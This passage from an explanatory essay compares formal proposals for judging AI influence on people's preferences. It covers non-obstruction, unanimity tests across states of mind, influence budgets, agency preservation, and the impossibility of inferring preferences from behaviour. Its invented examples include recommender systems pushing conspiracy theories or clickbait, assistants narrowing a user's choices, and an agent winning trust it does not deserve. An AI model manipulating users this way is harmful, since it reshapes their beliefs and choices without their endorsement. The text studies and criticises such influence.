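Someone still has to choose $S$. In one of Turner's examples, the agent helps with most goals but blocks torture, and few people would object. He also leaves out goals he considers silly, such as the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, because every agent obstructs it. But wanting no AI system to write to you is a similar goal, and a sensible one, as the complaints about the AI Village's thank-you emails show.

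### The function from goals to behaviour

One critic objected that Turner's definition shifts much of the difficulty to defining $\text{pol}$. This function has to specify how a person would behave in pursuit of any goal, including goals she has never had, and nobody knows how to write it down. The same agent can pass or fail depending on the level of human ability built into $\text{pol}$.

Another critic pointed out that if $\text{pol}$ assumes people plan well, the agent can do things that help skilled planners but ruin people who plan less well. For example, it could move the woman's savings to an account that pays generously if she files the right form every month but confiscates the money if she forgets. The agent passes because a woman who never forgets would do better at all three goals, even if the real woman forgets and loses her savings.

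If $\text{pol}$ includes people's mistakes, a different problem arises. Suppose someone is unsure which of two goals she has, and is about to adopt a plan that is ideal for the first but only 40% as good as it could be for the second. The agent knows of a plan that is 99% as good for the first and much better for the second. She would surely want to hear about it, but telling her would slightly reduce what she achieves for the first goal, so the condition, read strictly, forbids it. After talking to Turner, the critic agreed that a small margin would handle the likely cases, for instance if the agent had to preserve only 98% of what she could have achieved without it. The agent could then suggest the 99% plan, but still not a plan that achieves 5% less for one goal, however much it adds to the others.

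Turner accepts that nobody can work out how a person would behave for every goal they might have. He replies that he meant non-obstruction as a way to think about what AI systems do to people, not as a rule for an AI to follow, just as Kepler's laws describe the planets without being a method for getting to the moon. He adds that any analysis that ignored people's actual abilities would be plainly flawed.

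This answers the objection for his purpose, but a developer who claims that an agent leaves people no worse off needs something to measure. The developer could get a partial measure by assigning goals to people, as Liang and colleagues assigned requirements to their shoppers, and comparing those who have the agent with those who don't. That would estimate $V$ for a few goals, with real people making real mistakes, but not for untested goals. The comparison would also need a clear definition of "off", which is hard to give when many other AI systems are running.

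### Approval from every state of mind

Turner's condition concerns what people could achieve. Carroll and colleagues apply a similar idea to how people would rate what happens. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\Theta$ contains every state of mind that the person has some chance of reaching under some policy. The views in the last three sections each put one $\theta$ into this comparison. Here every reachable state of mind has to rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing, so none of the person's possible selves is harmed by its own standards.

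One argument for requiring unanimity is that a rule which adds up scores can override it. Carroll and colleagues construct a case with two states of mind. In the ordinary state, a person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, they score doing nothing at 25 and influence at 20. Each act of influence puts them in the influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns them to the ordinary one. Over three steps the totals are:

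| Who scores the steps | Do nothing three times | Influence twice, then do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The person in the ordinary state | 15 | 5 |
| The person in the influenced state | 75 | 65 |
| The person as they are at the start of each step | 15 | 45 |

The person prefers to be left alone in both states of mind. An agent that maximises the running total of their scores would still influence them, because they score everything higher once influenced. Unambiguous desirability rules out such influence.

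Doing nothing always passes the test, since the test only requires every state of mind to rate a policy at least as high as doing nothing. To find a better policy where one exists, Carroll and colleagues also require the agent to choose a *Pareto efficient* policy from those that pass. This means that if some state of mind rates another passing policy higher, a different state of mind rates it lower. They call the combined objective ParetoUD.

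Often the only policy left is to do nothing. Suppose the system exposes Bob to conspiracy theories in $k$ steps out of $H$. The natural Bob scores each exposure at −100 and each quiet step at +10, so the policy passes with him only if

$$-100k + 10(H-k) \ge 10H, \quad \text{that is, if } -110k \ge 0.$$

A single exposure makes this false. The influenced Bob would rate every exposure far above a quiet step, but his rating can't override the natural Bob's veto. The influenced Bob hates being left alone, but he can't veto it because doing nothing is the baseline. By the same calculation, the trainer can't nudge Diana off the couch, and the unhappy poet's veto prevents the assistant from encouraging Derek.

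In another of their examples, an active policy does pass. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. An agent can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three or four. If he aims for three, he drinks the two he originally wanted. In every state of mind he could reach, he aims for at least two, so he rates two units a day above one.

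The agent may not have made him better off. At the start he scores his situation at −1, because he misses his target. Once he is anxious he scores it at −5, even though he is drinking more. This drop doesn't affect the test, because the anxious man marks his situation down for anxiety whether he drinks one unit or two, so the anxiety cancels out when he compares them. All of a person's possible selves can therefore approve of a policy that makes the actual person feel worse. Carroll and colleagues themselves say the result in this example is hard to assess.

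The definition of $\Theta$ also creates a problem for capable agents. A state of mind counts as reachable if *any* policy could produce it, including one the agent would never follow. If an agent could convince someone that accepting help is shameful, the person in that state of mind counts as a judge, and may reject all the agent's help. A more persuasive agent could produce more states of mind, so fewer of its policies are likely to pass.

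### Eight rules compared

Carroll and colleagues compare ParetoUD with seven other objectives. Five of these match ideas in earlier sections. Each uses a different set of the person's standards: those they hold at each step, those they hold at the end, those they hold at the start, those they would have developed without the agent, or those they would hold in one state of mind that somebody has chosen as the right one, such as being better informed.

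The other two try to stop an agent from gaining by influencing people. One scores each step by the person's standards at the time, but allows only policies under which the person's states of mind develop with exactly the same probabilities as if the agent did nothing. The other makes the agent *myopic*, so that it considers only the current step and has no reason to change someone for the sake of later rewards. But myopia doesn't remove influence that is rewarded immediately. In another of their examples, a recommender system can serve news or clickbait. Readers enjoy the clickbait at first, then lose faith in the recommendations. A myopic system serves the clickbait because it doesn't take that later loss of faith into account.

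The table shows what each objective recommends if Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts tired, with at least three steps.

| Whose standards count | Bob | Derek | Diana | The man who drinks too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each step | Expose | Leave alone | Nudge | Leave alone |
| The person at the end | Expose | Push until the last step | Nudge | Leave alone |
| The person at the start | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone | Make him aim for three |
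| The person as they would have been without the agent | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone | Make him aim for three |
| The person at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| The person at each step, one step at a time | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone | Make him aim for four |
| One chosen state of mind | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
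| Every reachable state of mind | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Make him aim for three |

These views always treat Bob and Diana alike, because their cases have the same numbers. Someone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana can get both results only by choosing the right state of mind separately for each, which is the choice these views were meant to avoid.

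Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives are flawed because each either leads the system to influence people in ways they may not want or is so risk-averse that it often recommends doing nothing. They think developers will have to trade off cautious improvements, which favour inaction, against making contested decisions about which influence is acceptable. They suggest that if only inaction passes the unanimity test, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

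The examples are small and invented, so they prove that each rule can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. For example, a friend can persuade Diana to go for a run without considering what every possible version of Diana would want, and Diana may well thank her.

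### Doing no worse than the user would alone

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asks for something less demanding. Her *Hippocratic principle* holds that an AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, in expectation, according to the user's own beliefs. In simplified symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\left[V \mid \text{the AI acts}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\left[V \mid \text{the user acts alone}\right],$$

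where $V$ is the value of the result to the user and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}$ is the average over the possibilities as the user sees them.

This condition helps a user decide whether to run an AI they already have or keep looking for a better design. Continuing to look is one way of handling things alone, so if the AI meets the condition, running it is at least as good by the user's own estimate.

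Under this principle, unlike non-obstruction and unambiguous desirability, an action can pass even if it is worse from some standpoints. In an invented example, a user thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants a quiet holiday and a 20% chance that she wants company. An agent's booking would be 10 points better than her own if she wants quiet and 5 points worse if she wants company. On average she gains $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 5 = 7$ points, so the booking passes. It would fail Turner's test if both goals were in the protected set.

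The drawback is that the principle still relies on a judge, the user with her current beliefs. If Fred is certain that his diamond is in box A, he expects to be worse off when an agent hands him box B. The agent satisfies the principle only if Fred also believes that it may know something he doesn't. This gives the agent a reason to tell him what it knows before acting. But it also makes the result depend on how much he trusts the agent, and an agent can win trust it doesn't deserve.

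### Caps on how far an agent may change people

Most of the difficult cases arise because an agent changes someone a great deal. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting that change. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, so they reject forbidding it altogether. They also object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in practice.

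Their limit compares a person's expected state of mind under the agent's policy with her expected state of mind under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right).$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance between states of mind. A policy is allowed only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step } t.$$

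$B$ is the total budget for influence up to the final step $T$, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit for any one step. The reference policy does not have to be inaction. For a program that teaches children, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the reference, because children's interests are expected to change at school.

Suppose a woman's liking for opera would stay at 20 out of 100 without a music assistant. With it, her liking rises by one point a week for five weeks. The weekly gaps between the two are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the assistant has used 15 points of its budget. If her liking had jumped to 25 in the first week and stayed there, the assistant would have used 25 points. A change uses more of the budget the earlier it happens and the longer it lasts.

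The limit for each step works less well. Kanwal and Tran intend it to restrict the speed of change, but the formula restricts how far the person is from the baseline. With $\delta_{\max} = 5$, the assistant that raises her liking by five points overnight stays within the limit as long as her liking stays at 25, while the assistant that raises it by one point a week breaks the limit in week six. To restrict speed, the formula would have to cap how much the distance from the baseline grows each week.

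Because the formula uses averages, it can also miss influence that pushes in opposite directions. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to raise her liking for opera by ten points or lower it by ten. Her expected liking is still 20, so the formula shows no influence. The formula could overlook a news service that pushed half its readers towards one political extreme and half towards the other for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count both cases as influence, because it compares the probabilities of all the paths a person's state of mind could take.

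Even a perfect measure of distance would not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and getting Diana off the couch might use the same amount of the budget. Kanwal and Tran say their main concern is with large or rapid changes, especially ones that leave people worse off, but their inequalities have no term for whether people end up better or worse off. They admit that using no intervention as the baseline protects against manipulation but is inadequate when the person's life already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They also leave the budget, the distance measure and the reference policy for others to choose.

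They combine the cap with other constraints. Two of these are that the agent must not increase people's factual errors about things that shape their preferences, and that the person must endorse what happened, judging from her state of mind at the end. This makes the later self a judge again, but the agent has had only limited scope to reshape her. The combination seems more promising than either part alone. The opera lover's thanks would still count, but Bob's enthusiasm after his conversion would not if the conversion had exceeded the cap.

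### Protecting the power to choose

Some people would rather protect a person's control over her life than any particular set of preferences. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that it isn't enough for AI systems to do what people intend, because the systems can change those intentions. They use *agency* to mean people's power to control their present and future social, political and economic goals. To have this power, people must be able to predict the effects of their actions as well as change things.

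They argue that a system rewarded for fulfilling people's intentions will have an easier time when those intentions are simpler and more predictable. For example, a woman asks an assistant where to eat. Each suggestion is good, she takes it, and the assistant learns from her choice. Over time it drops the options she hasn't chosen, and she stops thinking of them. A year later she goes to the same two restaurants and is satisfied with both. The assistant has done what she wanted at every step and has never lied to or pressured her.

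Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who take recommendations from truthful, non-coercive systems of this kind. They report that a system able to affect people's values could drastically change their goals, even if its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The simulation illustrates how small effects can build up when they all point the same way, but it only shows what follows from its assumptions, and real people get bored, talk to friends and walk past new restaurants. One remedy they suggest is a fixed limit on a system's influence over values, similar to the cap in *Constructive Alignment*.

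Their main proposal is that a system must preserve people's agency as a separate aim, alongside fulfilling their wishes. A loss of agency would count against a policy even if the person was content with it. They doubt that people would notice such a loss, because people can still feel in control after they have lost control. If they are right, an observer would learn very little by asking the woman whether she feels free to eat where she likes.

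Mitelut and colleagues hold that AI systems, not humans, must increasingly evaluate effects on agency. Here, too, their proposal departs from the standard of people's own lights. A man who hates planning meals and gladly hands the job to an assistant permanently has given up some control. If the assistant keeps returning decisions to him to protect his long-term agency, it is following its own view of what is good for him. He might come to agree with that view, or he might only be annoyed that he has to plan meals again.

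Non-obstruction is easier to reconcile with his wishes, because it protects his ability to take the job back without requiring him to do so. It also gives a reason to check whether he still can. If he has forgotten how to cook, or the assistant has cancelled every account he would need, he can no longer do as well without it as he could have if he had never switched it on.

### How many standpoints to protect

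If every standpoint in a set has a veto, adding another can never let an agent do more and will often make it do less. Suppose each standpoint has a 95% chance of accepting an act, and they decide independently. Then 20 standpoints would all accept it about 36% of the time, and 100 would all accept it about 0.6% of the time. One person's possible selves are not independent, so the real decline should be slower. For example, nearly all of them would want their money back if a shop overcharged them, so almost any set of judges would let an agent claim the refund.

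The trade-off matters most when people want help to change, as they do from a teacher, a therapist or a trainer. Much of the value of such help comes from changing their preferences, but they may object before those preferences have changed. Using a wide set of standpoints protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it also rules out the help that would get Diana to exercise. The test doesn't count what Diana loses by staying on the couch, because it compares every policy with inaction. Passing the test is also weak evidence that people are glad of the help, since a policy passes even if every state of mind rates it exactly as high as doing nothing.

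A narrower set would permit more, but somebody has to decide which standpoints to drop and give a reason. It seems reasonable to exclude states of mind that only deception could produce, which would stop a persuasive agent from filling the set with fanatics. That exclusion would not help Diana, because the standpoint that blocks the trainer is her ordinary state on a tired evening, which nobody deceived her into. Someone must overrule the tired Diana to let the trainer nudge her. Diana herself probably has the best claim to do so, by telling the trainer on a day when she has energy to ignore her next excuse.

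## Whether preferences and regret can be read from behaviour

Diana can tell her trainer to ignore tomorrow's excuses, but most people never give an agent such a clear instruction. The agent usually has only a record of what they did, such as the bookings they cancelled and the suggestions they took. Every view in the last four sections depends on facts about what people prefer, and in practice someone has to infer them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that use a record of someone's choices to infer the reward function those choices serve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences, however much of it an observer sees.

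### A planner and a reward function

What a person does depends on what she wants and on how she goes about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the part that turns wants into behaviour a *planner*. It contains all her skill, and also her biases and forgetfulness. If $R$ is her reward function, $p$ her planner and $\pi_h$ the rule for what she would do in every situation, then

$$p(R) = \pi_h.$$

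An observer can learn $\pi_h$ at best, and wants to know $R$. The equation has two unknowns.

In the smallest case, a waiter offers a woman tea or coffee and she takes the tea. Two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Score for tea | Score for coffee | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational, with reward $R$ | +1 | −1 | Takes the highest score | Tea |
| Perfectly perverse, with reward $-R$ | −1 | +1 | Takes the lowest score | Tea |

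The same trick works for any behaviour. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with a reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

For every explanation of a person's behaviour, including one that gives her ordinary human biases, there is another that fits the same behaviour but in which she wants the exact opposite and always chooses wrongly. If she dislikes coffee, an agent that believed the second explanation would bring her some and treat her refusal as another mistake.

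Armstrong and Mindermann prove in general that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. The result is strong and easy to prove because it assumes nothing about how people choose. It holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

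Economists have long known a milder form of the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices can't identify a person's rewards, beliefs and patience together without further restrictions. A man who carries an umbrella may think rain fairly likely and mildly dislike getting wet, or think it unlikely and hate getting wet. His expected loss is 5 points whether he sees a 50% chance of losing 10 or a 10% chance of losing 50. One solution is to assume that people's beliefs are accurate. Another is to infer beliefs in cases where the reward is obvious, such as a player serving in a game they want to win. Both solutions still assume that people choose sensibly given their beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption too.

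The problem also affects the choice of a judge. In a post on assigning values to humans, Armstrong describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. An observer could say that the switch overrides the agent's wish to press the first button, like coercive brain surgery, that it frees the agent from an unwelcome obligation to press the first button when it always wanted the second, or that it changes what the agent enjoys. Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories can be explained in all three ways. He clicks on the same things under each explanation, so his clicks can't show whether Bob before or after the conversion should judge the result.

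### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. It seems simpler to say that the woman likes tea than that she hates it and keeps failing to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations of a person are absurd. One is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that at each moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.

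Any explanation of a person has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The absurd explanations add only a line or two to that program, which makes them nearly as short as an explanation can be. The reversed version of an explanation is about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs. Preferring simpler explanations therefore barely helps to distinguish what people want from its opposite.

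Unlike the earlier result, this one needs some assumptions. The programming language has to be a reasonable one, in which those small additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of the woman is "00", but only by building that explanation into the language.

They also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to account for how strong each bias is, for instance why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree across cultures, and with their own earlier opinions, about which choices are rational. The claim about length seems the weakest step. Human behaviour is complicated too, and if the brain produces it through something like wants and mistakes, the shortest program for the behaviour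 might already contain them. Even then, the reversed twin would be nearly as short.

### Regret as an assumption about what people want

An observer therefore has to add an assumption that observation can't supply. In the 2017 post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong calls an assumption normative if it favours one explanation over another when both predict the same behaviour. No evidence could confirm such an assumption, so he regards it as part of the definition of what a person wants, not as a way of discovering it. His example is the stipulation that people's feelings and expressions of regret, in the ordinary sense, carry true information about their reward.

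He imagines someone who has a 50% chance of getting a sword and otherwise gets an iPhone. She then says she is happy or unhappy with the gift. Her reward function has four weights. The first, $\alpha$, is how much more she values the sword than the iPhone, and it is negative if she prefers the iPhone. The second, $\beta$, is how much more she likes saying "happy" than "unhappy", whichever gift she got. The third, $\gamma$, adjusts $\beta$ if she got the sword, and the fourth, $\delta$, adjusts it if she got the iPhone. At this stage her words are just actions, with no meaning.

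Suppose she would say "happy" after a sword and "unhappy" after an iPhone. If she is rational, she says whatever scores higher, so

$$\beta + \gamma \ge 0 \ge \beta + \delta.$$

If she is perverse, she says whatever scores lower, and both signs turn round:

$$\beta + \gamma \le 0 \le \beta + \delta.$$

Neither line contains $\alpha$. She had no say in which gift she got, so nothing she has done yet bears on which one she wanted. The stipulation about regret adds the missing condition, $\alpha \ge 0$. With $\beta$ set to zero and the other weights to plus or minus one, the possibilities are:

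| Planner | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | What she is like | After the stipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | +1 | −1 | Wants the sword and says so | Survives |
| Rational | −1 | +1 | −1 | Wants the iPhone and successfully pretends otherwise | Ruled out |
| Perverse | +1 | −1 | +1 | Wants the sword, tries to hide it and fails | Survives |
| Perverse | −1 | −1 | +1 | Wants the iPhone, tries to say so and fails | Ruled out |

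The stipulation rules out the successful liar only by assuming that nobody like her exists. The failed liar is still possible, because she tries to lie but says something true. This doesn't matter for an agent choosing her next gift, since both of the remaining candidates want a sword.

To distinguish between the remaining explanations, Armstrong lets her influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and is then happy with it, she seems to be good at pursuing what she wants. She might still be competent at getting gifts and perverse when she speaks, or the other way round, but such mixed planners take longer to describe. Simplicity can now help choose between the explanations, especially if the experiment is repeated with variations, because the stipulation has already ruled out the fully reversed one.

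Armstrong says the stipulation "kinda" gives a good definition of reward. Someone who opens a present in front of a beloved but formal relative may not say what she thinks of it. Allowing for such cases takes a long list of exceptions, and then simplicity no longer helps much. Asking people which expressions of regret are usually genuine means stipulating that their answers are right. Armstrong also warns that relying on regret alone could produce an agent that merely minimises regret. An agent that counted only expressed regret could do well by discouraging replies, as the "no reply needed" email in the AI Village did.

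Real cases are also harder than the example because the inference used what she would say after *either* gift, but an observer sees her open only one. The woman who moved to another city says she is glad, but she would have said the same if she had stayed, so an observer can't infer the sign of $\alpha$ from her gladness. A reader of Armstrong's post describes the reverse case, in which a person regrets whatever she chooses, so her regret is equally uninformative.

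### How people manage to read one another

Friends often choose each other decent presents, which is hard to explain if behaviour reveals so little about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation. For example, almost everyone regards the effect of an irrelevant number on a price as a mistake rather than something people value.

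In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that people read each other's preferences through empathy. They model others on themselves, which gives them an idea of both what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. This should work best between people who are alike, but it can fail even between humans. The Village's staff misjudged how programmers would take the emails.

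An AI system doesn't start with human empathy, and *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* says that it could not acquire our understanding of other minds just by observing us. Language models, however, learn from text in which people constantly say what they want and call each other's choices foolish. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the text supplies assumptions along with observations, but it makes the theorem less alarming, since nobody has to write all the assumptions by hand. The assumptions still come from the people who wrote the text and trained the model, and the same post warns that programmers who "correct" such a system are often adding their own preferences.

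A few obvious constraints might also rule out many wrong explanations of a person's behaviour. One reader told Armstrong that he had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, so any explanation on which he wanted to be stabbed can be discarded. Armstrong replied that discarding a particular explanation is easy, but a vast number remain. Adding enough constraints to leave only the right one, he said, would amount to writing out the man's preferences by hand. The reader thought it might be enough if harmful explanations became rare among those that were left. They disagreed about how many constraints are needed, and neither had a tested list. The sandwich case probably needs very few. Deciding whether someone's late-night scrolling is a pleasure or a lapse needs more, and *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* discusses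 the related case of a company trying to identify clickbait. Armstrong wants programmers to realise that they are making assumptions there, and not approximating a category that exists independently of them.

### Acting well on every plausible reading

An agent may not need to know what someone wants if it can find an act that is good whatever she wants. Taken literally, this is hopeless. Let $V_R(a)$ be the value of the agent's act $a$ by the reward function $R$. Its regret in the technical sense is how far it falls short of the best available act. For $R$ and its reversed twin these shortfalls are

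$$\max V_R - V_R(a) \quad \text{and} \quad V_R(a) - \min V_R.$$

The amounts by which an act falls short of the best act under $R$ and under $-R$ always add up to the difference between the best and worst acts, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. If the acts score from 0 to 100 by $R$, an act that scores 70 falls short by 30 if $R$ is right and by 70 if $-R$ is right. An act that scores 50 falls short by 50 either way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

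The proposal is more useful if it covers only *plausible* readings, which leaves out the reversed twin. Suppose a man pays for a gym membership and never goes. He may want to exercise but lack the willpower, he may have lost interest and forgotten to cancel, or he may like having the option. Cancelling the membership is right on only one of these readings. A message before the next payment, with a cancellation link, suits all three fairly well. The agent still makes a normative assumption when it lists the plausible readings, but people can agree on a list more easily than on a single answer. The approach fails if the true reading isn't on the list.

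### Interviews and evidence from inside the head

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, asking a person what they want adds less than it seems to, because the person's policy, $\pi_h$, already includes everything they would say. The answer is evidence of what the person wants only if the observer assumes that such answers tend to be true. Most people make that assumption every day, and the theorem gives no reason to stop, but it shows that collecting more answers can't justify the assumption.

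Evidence about how someone reached a decision can distinguish preferences that behaviour alone can't, since two people can behave identically for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls, rather than folds, when her opponent bets with great confidence. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Examining her reasoning would tell them apart, because she reasons from the cards in the first case and from his behaviour in the second.

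The theorem covers only what can be learned from behaviour, so it does not rule out learning more from a person's brain. But an observer would have to know which brain process represents, for example, the "chance of winning". Brain processes have no labels, and even the variable names in a computer program may mislead. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) lists this among the field's philosophical problems, since it is unclear how to work out what a system values from its physical or computational structure. Brain scans and stress hormones can still support a conclusion if someone has already checked them against people whose wants were clear from what they said, but the observer is then relying on those earlier reports.

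### What stronger assumptions can recover

Most recent work fixes some assumptions about how people choose and asks what can be learned given those. The commonest is that people are noisily rational, or *Boltzmann rational*. They choose better options more often, and the odds depend on how much better they are:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}.$$

Here $\beta$ stands for how reliably the person picks what she prefers, not for what it meant in the sword example. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time. She values thrillers about one point more if $\beta = 1$, but only about half a point more if $\beta = 2$. We can't tell from her choices alone which is right.

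Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a viewer who is still finding out which films she likes. If an observer assumes only that she improves, so that her average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero, he can identify her best option well by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. He can't recover how strongly she prefers it, because a person who slightly prefers thrillers and one who can't stand anything else may both end up watching only thrillers. Any method he uses will keep making large errors about at least one possible viewer, however long he observes her. If he also assumes that she is Boltzmann rational and that her estimates of her own tastes become accurate, the frequencies of her choices reveal the strengths of her preferences. To weigh a large benefit to one person against a small annoyance to another, an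 agent therefore has to rely on the stronger assumption.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering $\beta$ wherever a cognitive bias is likely to distort people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. If one answer is better by a point, a rater with $\beta = 2$ picks it about 88% of the time and a rater with $\beta = 0.5$ about 62%, so a choice made at the lower value is weaker evidence. This is a sensible precaution, but deciding where bias is likely again requires a normative assumption. A low $\beta$ also describes people who err at random, so if flattery pushes most raters the same way, lowering $\beta$ weakens the wrong conclusion without reversing it.

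Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that a systematic error can be completely invisible in someone's choices. Their users repeatedly pick among options with unknown chances of success, and learn from what they think happened. Imagine a diner who remembers every good meal correctly but remembers half of the bad ones as good. A restaurant that pleases her 40% of the time seems to please her

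$$0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$$

of the time. If all her restaurants are distorted like this, she makes exactly the choices that an accurate diner would make in a town with better restaurants. An observer who sees where she eats, but not how the meals were, can't tell the two apart. In simulations, statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than a coin toss.

People with confirmation bias discount bad outcomes more the surer they already are, so a user can stick with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, biased users had built up 17 times as much regret as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices, where regret means the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Steady use of an agent's service therefore doesn't prove that the service suits people.

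Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making a user's favoured option fail several times in a row. An accurate user then gives up on the option, while a biased one carries on. In their simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two types almost completely. A gentler version, which waits until the user picks the option unprompted, took 27 rounds but put an accurate user through only about ten failures. The test doesn't work for every fixed distortion, and nobody has tried it on human users. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would drive people away and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend consented, low-stakes tests with evidence that users can check, which is similar to showing gym members their own attendance records.

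### Preferences as a stance

Armstrong draws a more radical conclusion from the impossibility results. In his post on preferences as a stance, he argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation an observer adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. This extends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. Armstrong's observer instead wants to find preferences to satisfy. People instinctively take much the same stance towards each other, so it feels like plain observation. In Armstrong's view, a superintelligent AI could watch every video feed in the world, predict us perfectly, and conclude that humans are fully rational, and it would not be wrong.

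Veedrac, whose comment prompted the post, objects that he prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this has the facts wrong. He compares preferences to temperature. Temperature can be measured on many scales, including ones that run backwards, but some things really are hotter than others. The comparison shows that the existence of many models doesn't prove there is no fact behind them. Armstrong replies that an arbitrary outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. This doesn't bother him much, because people can, to some extent, define their preferences through empathy and self-reflection.

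If Armstrong is right, real gladness seems harder to distinguish from attributed gladness. Pike's fury and Laurie Blake's thanks are both behaviour that somebody has to interpret, and an agent might claim that its own interpretation is as good as anyone's. But reported gladness still differs from attributed gladness, because a report requires the person to have expressed something. The other recipients were silent, so they reported no gladness, whatever stance an interpreter takes.

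An agent also cannot interpret people however it likes once they have spoken. To count Pike as glad, it would have to assume a planner that makes him insult what he welcomes. If it assumed the same planner for Blake, it would have to read her thanks as a complaint. It could assume a different planner for each, but it would need a reason other than wanting a better total.

The stance view weakens the idea that a real gladness lies behind every report and that a good enough observer would find it. On Armstrong's account, the nearest thing to such gladness is an interpretation that the person recognises as her own. This seems too weak for someone in agony, and Veedrac is surely right that the pain is bad for her whether or not anyone interprets it. The account is more convincing for Mary, who prefers whichever health plan is her default. If Sugden is right that no inner self has a settled view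 of insurance, an agent that reports which plan she really wanted has chosen for her.

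## Whether approval at the time predicts later regret

Mary can tell an agent whether she is happy with her health plan today. Developers collect this kind of feedback in bulk, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. A user who clicks thumbs-up is reporting that she is happy with the agent's advice, but she may regret following it a few days later.

How well approval predicts regret depends on two probabilities:

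$$P(\text{regret later} \mid \text{thumbs-up}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{regret later} \mid \text{thumbs-down}).$$

A thumbs-up is a good sign if, say, 5% of the people who approved later have regrets, compared with 40% of those who disapproved, but it doesn't help predict regret if both figures are 20%. To estimate these rates, a researcher has to hear from the same people twice, as Liang and colleagues did with the shoppers in their chatbot study. A much larger study of real conversations relied instead on what users happened to write.

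### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion, in which an assistant can cause a person to hold false beliefs (*reality distortion*), make moral judgements that aren't really her own (*value judgment distortion*), or act in ways that don't fit her values (*action distortion*). They chose these because each can lead people to do things they later regret.

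Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She might come to believe the land is scrub when endangered species live there. She might know about the species but give in to pressure to put economic needs first. Or she might value the forest but, short of time, let an assistant draft a public comment that misstates her position.

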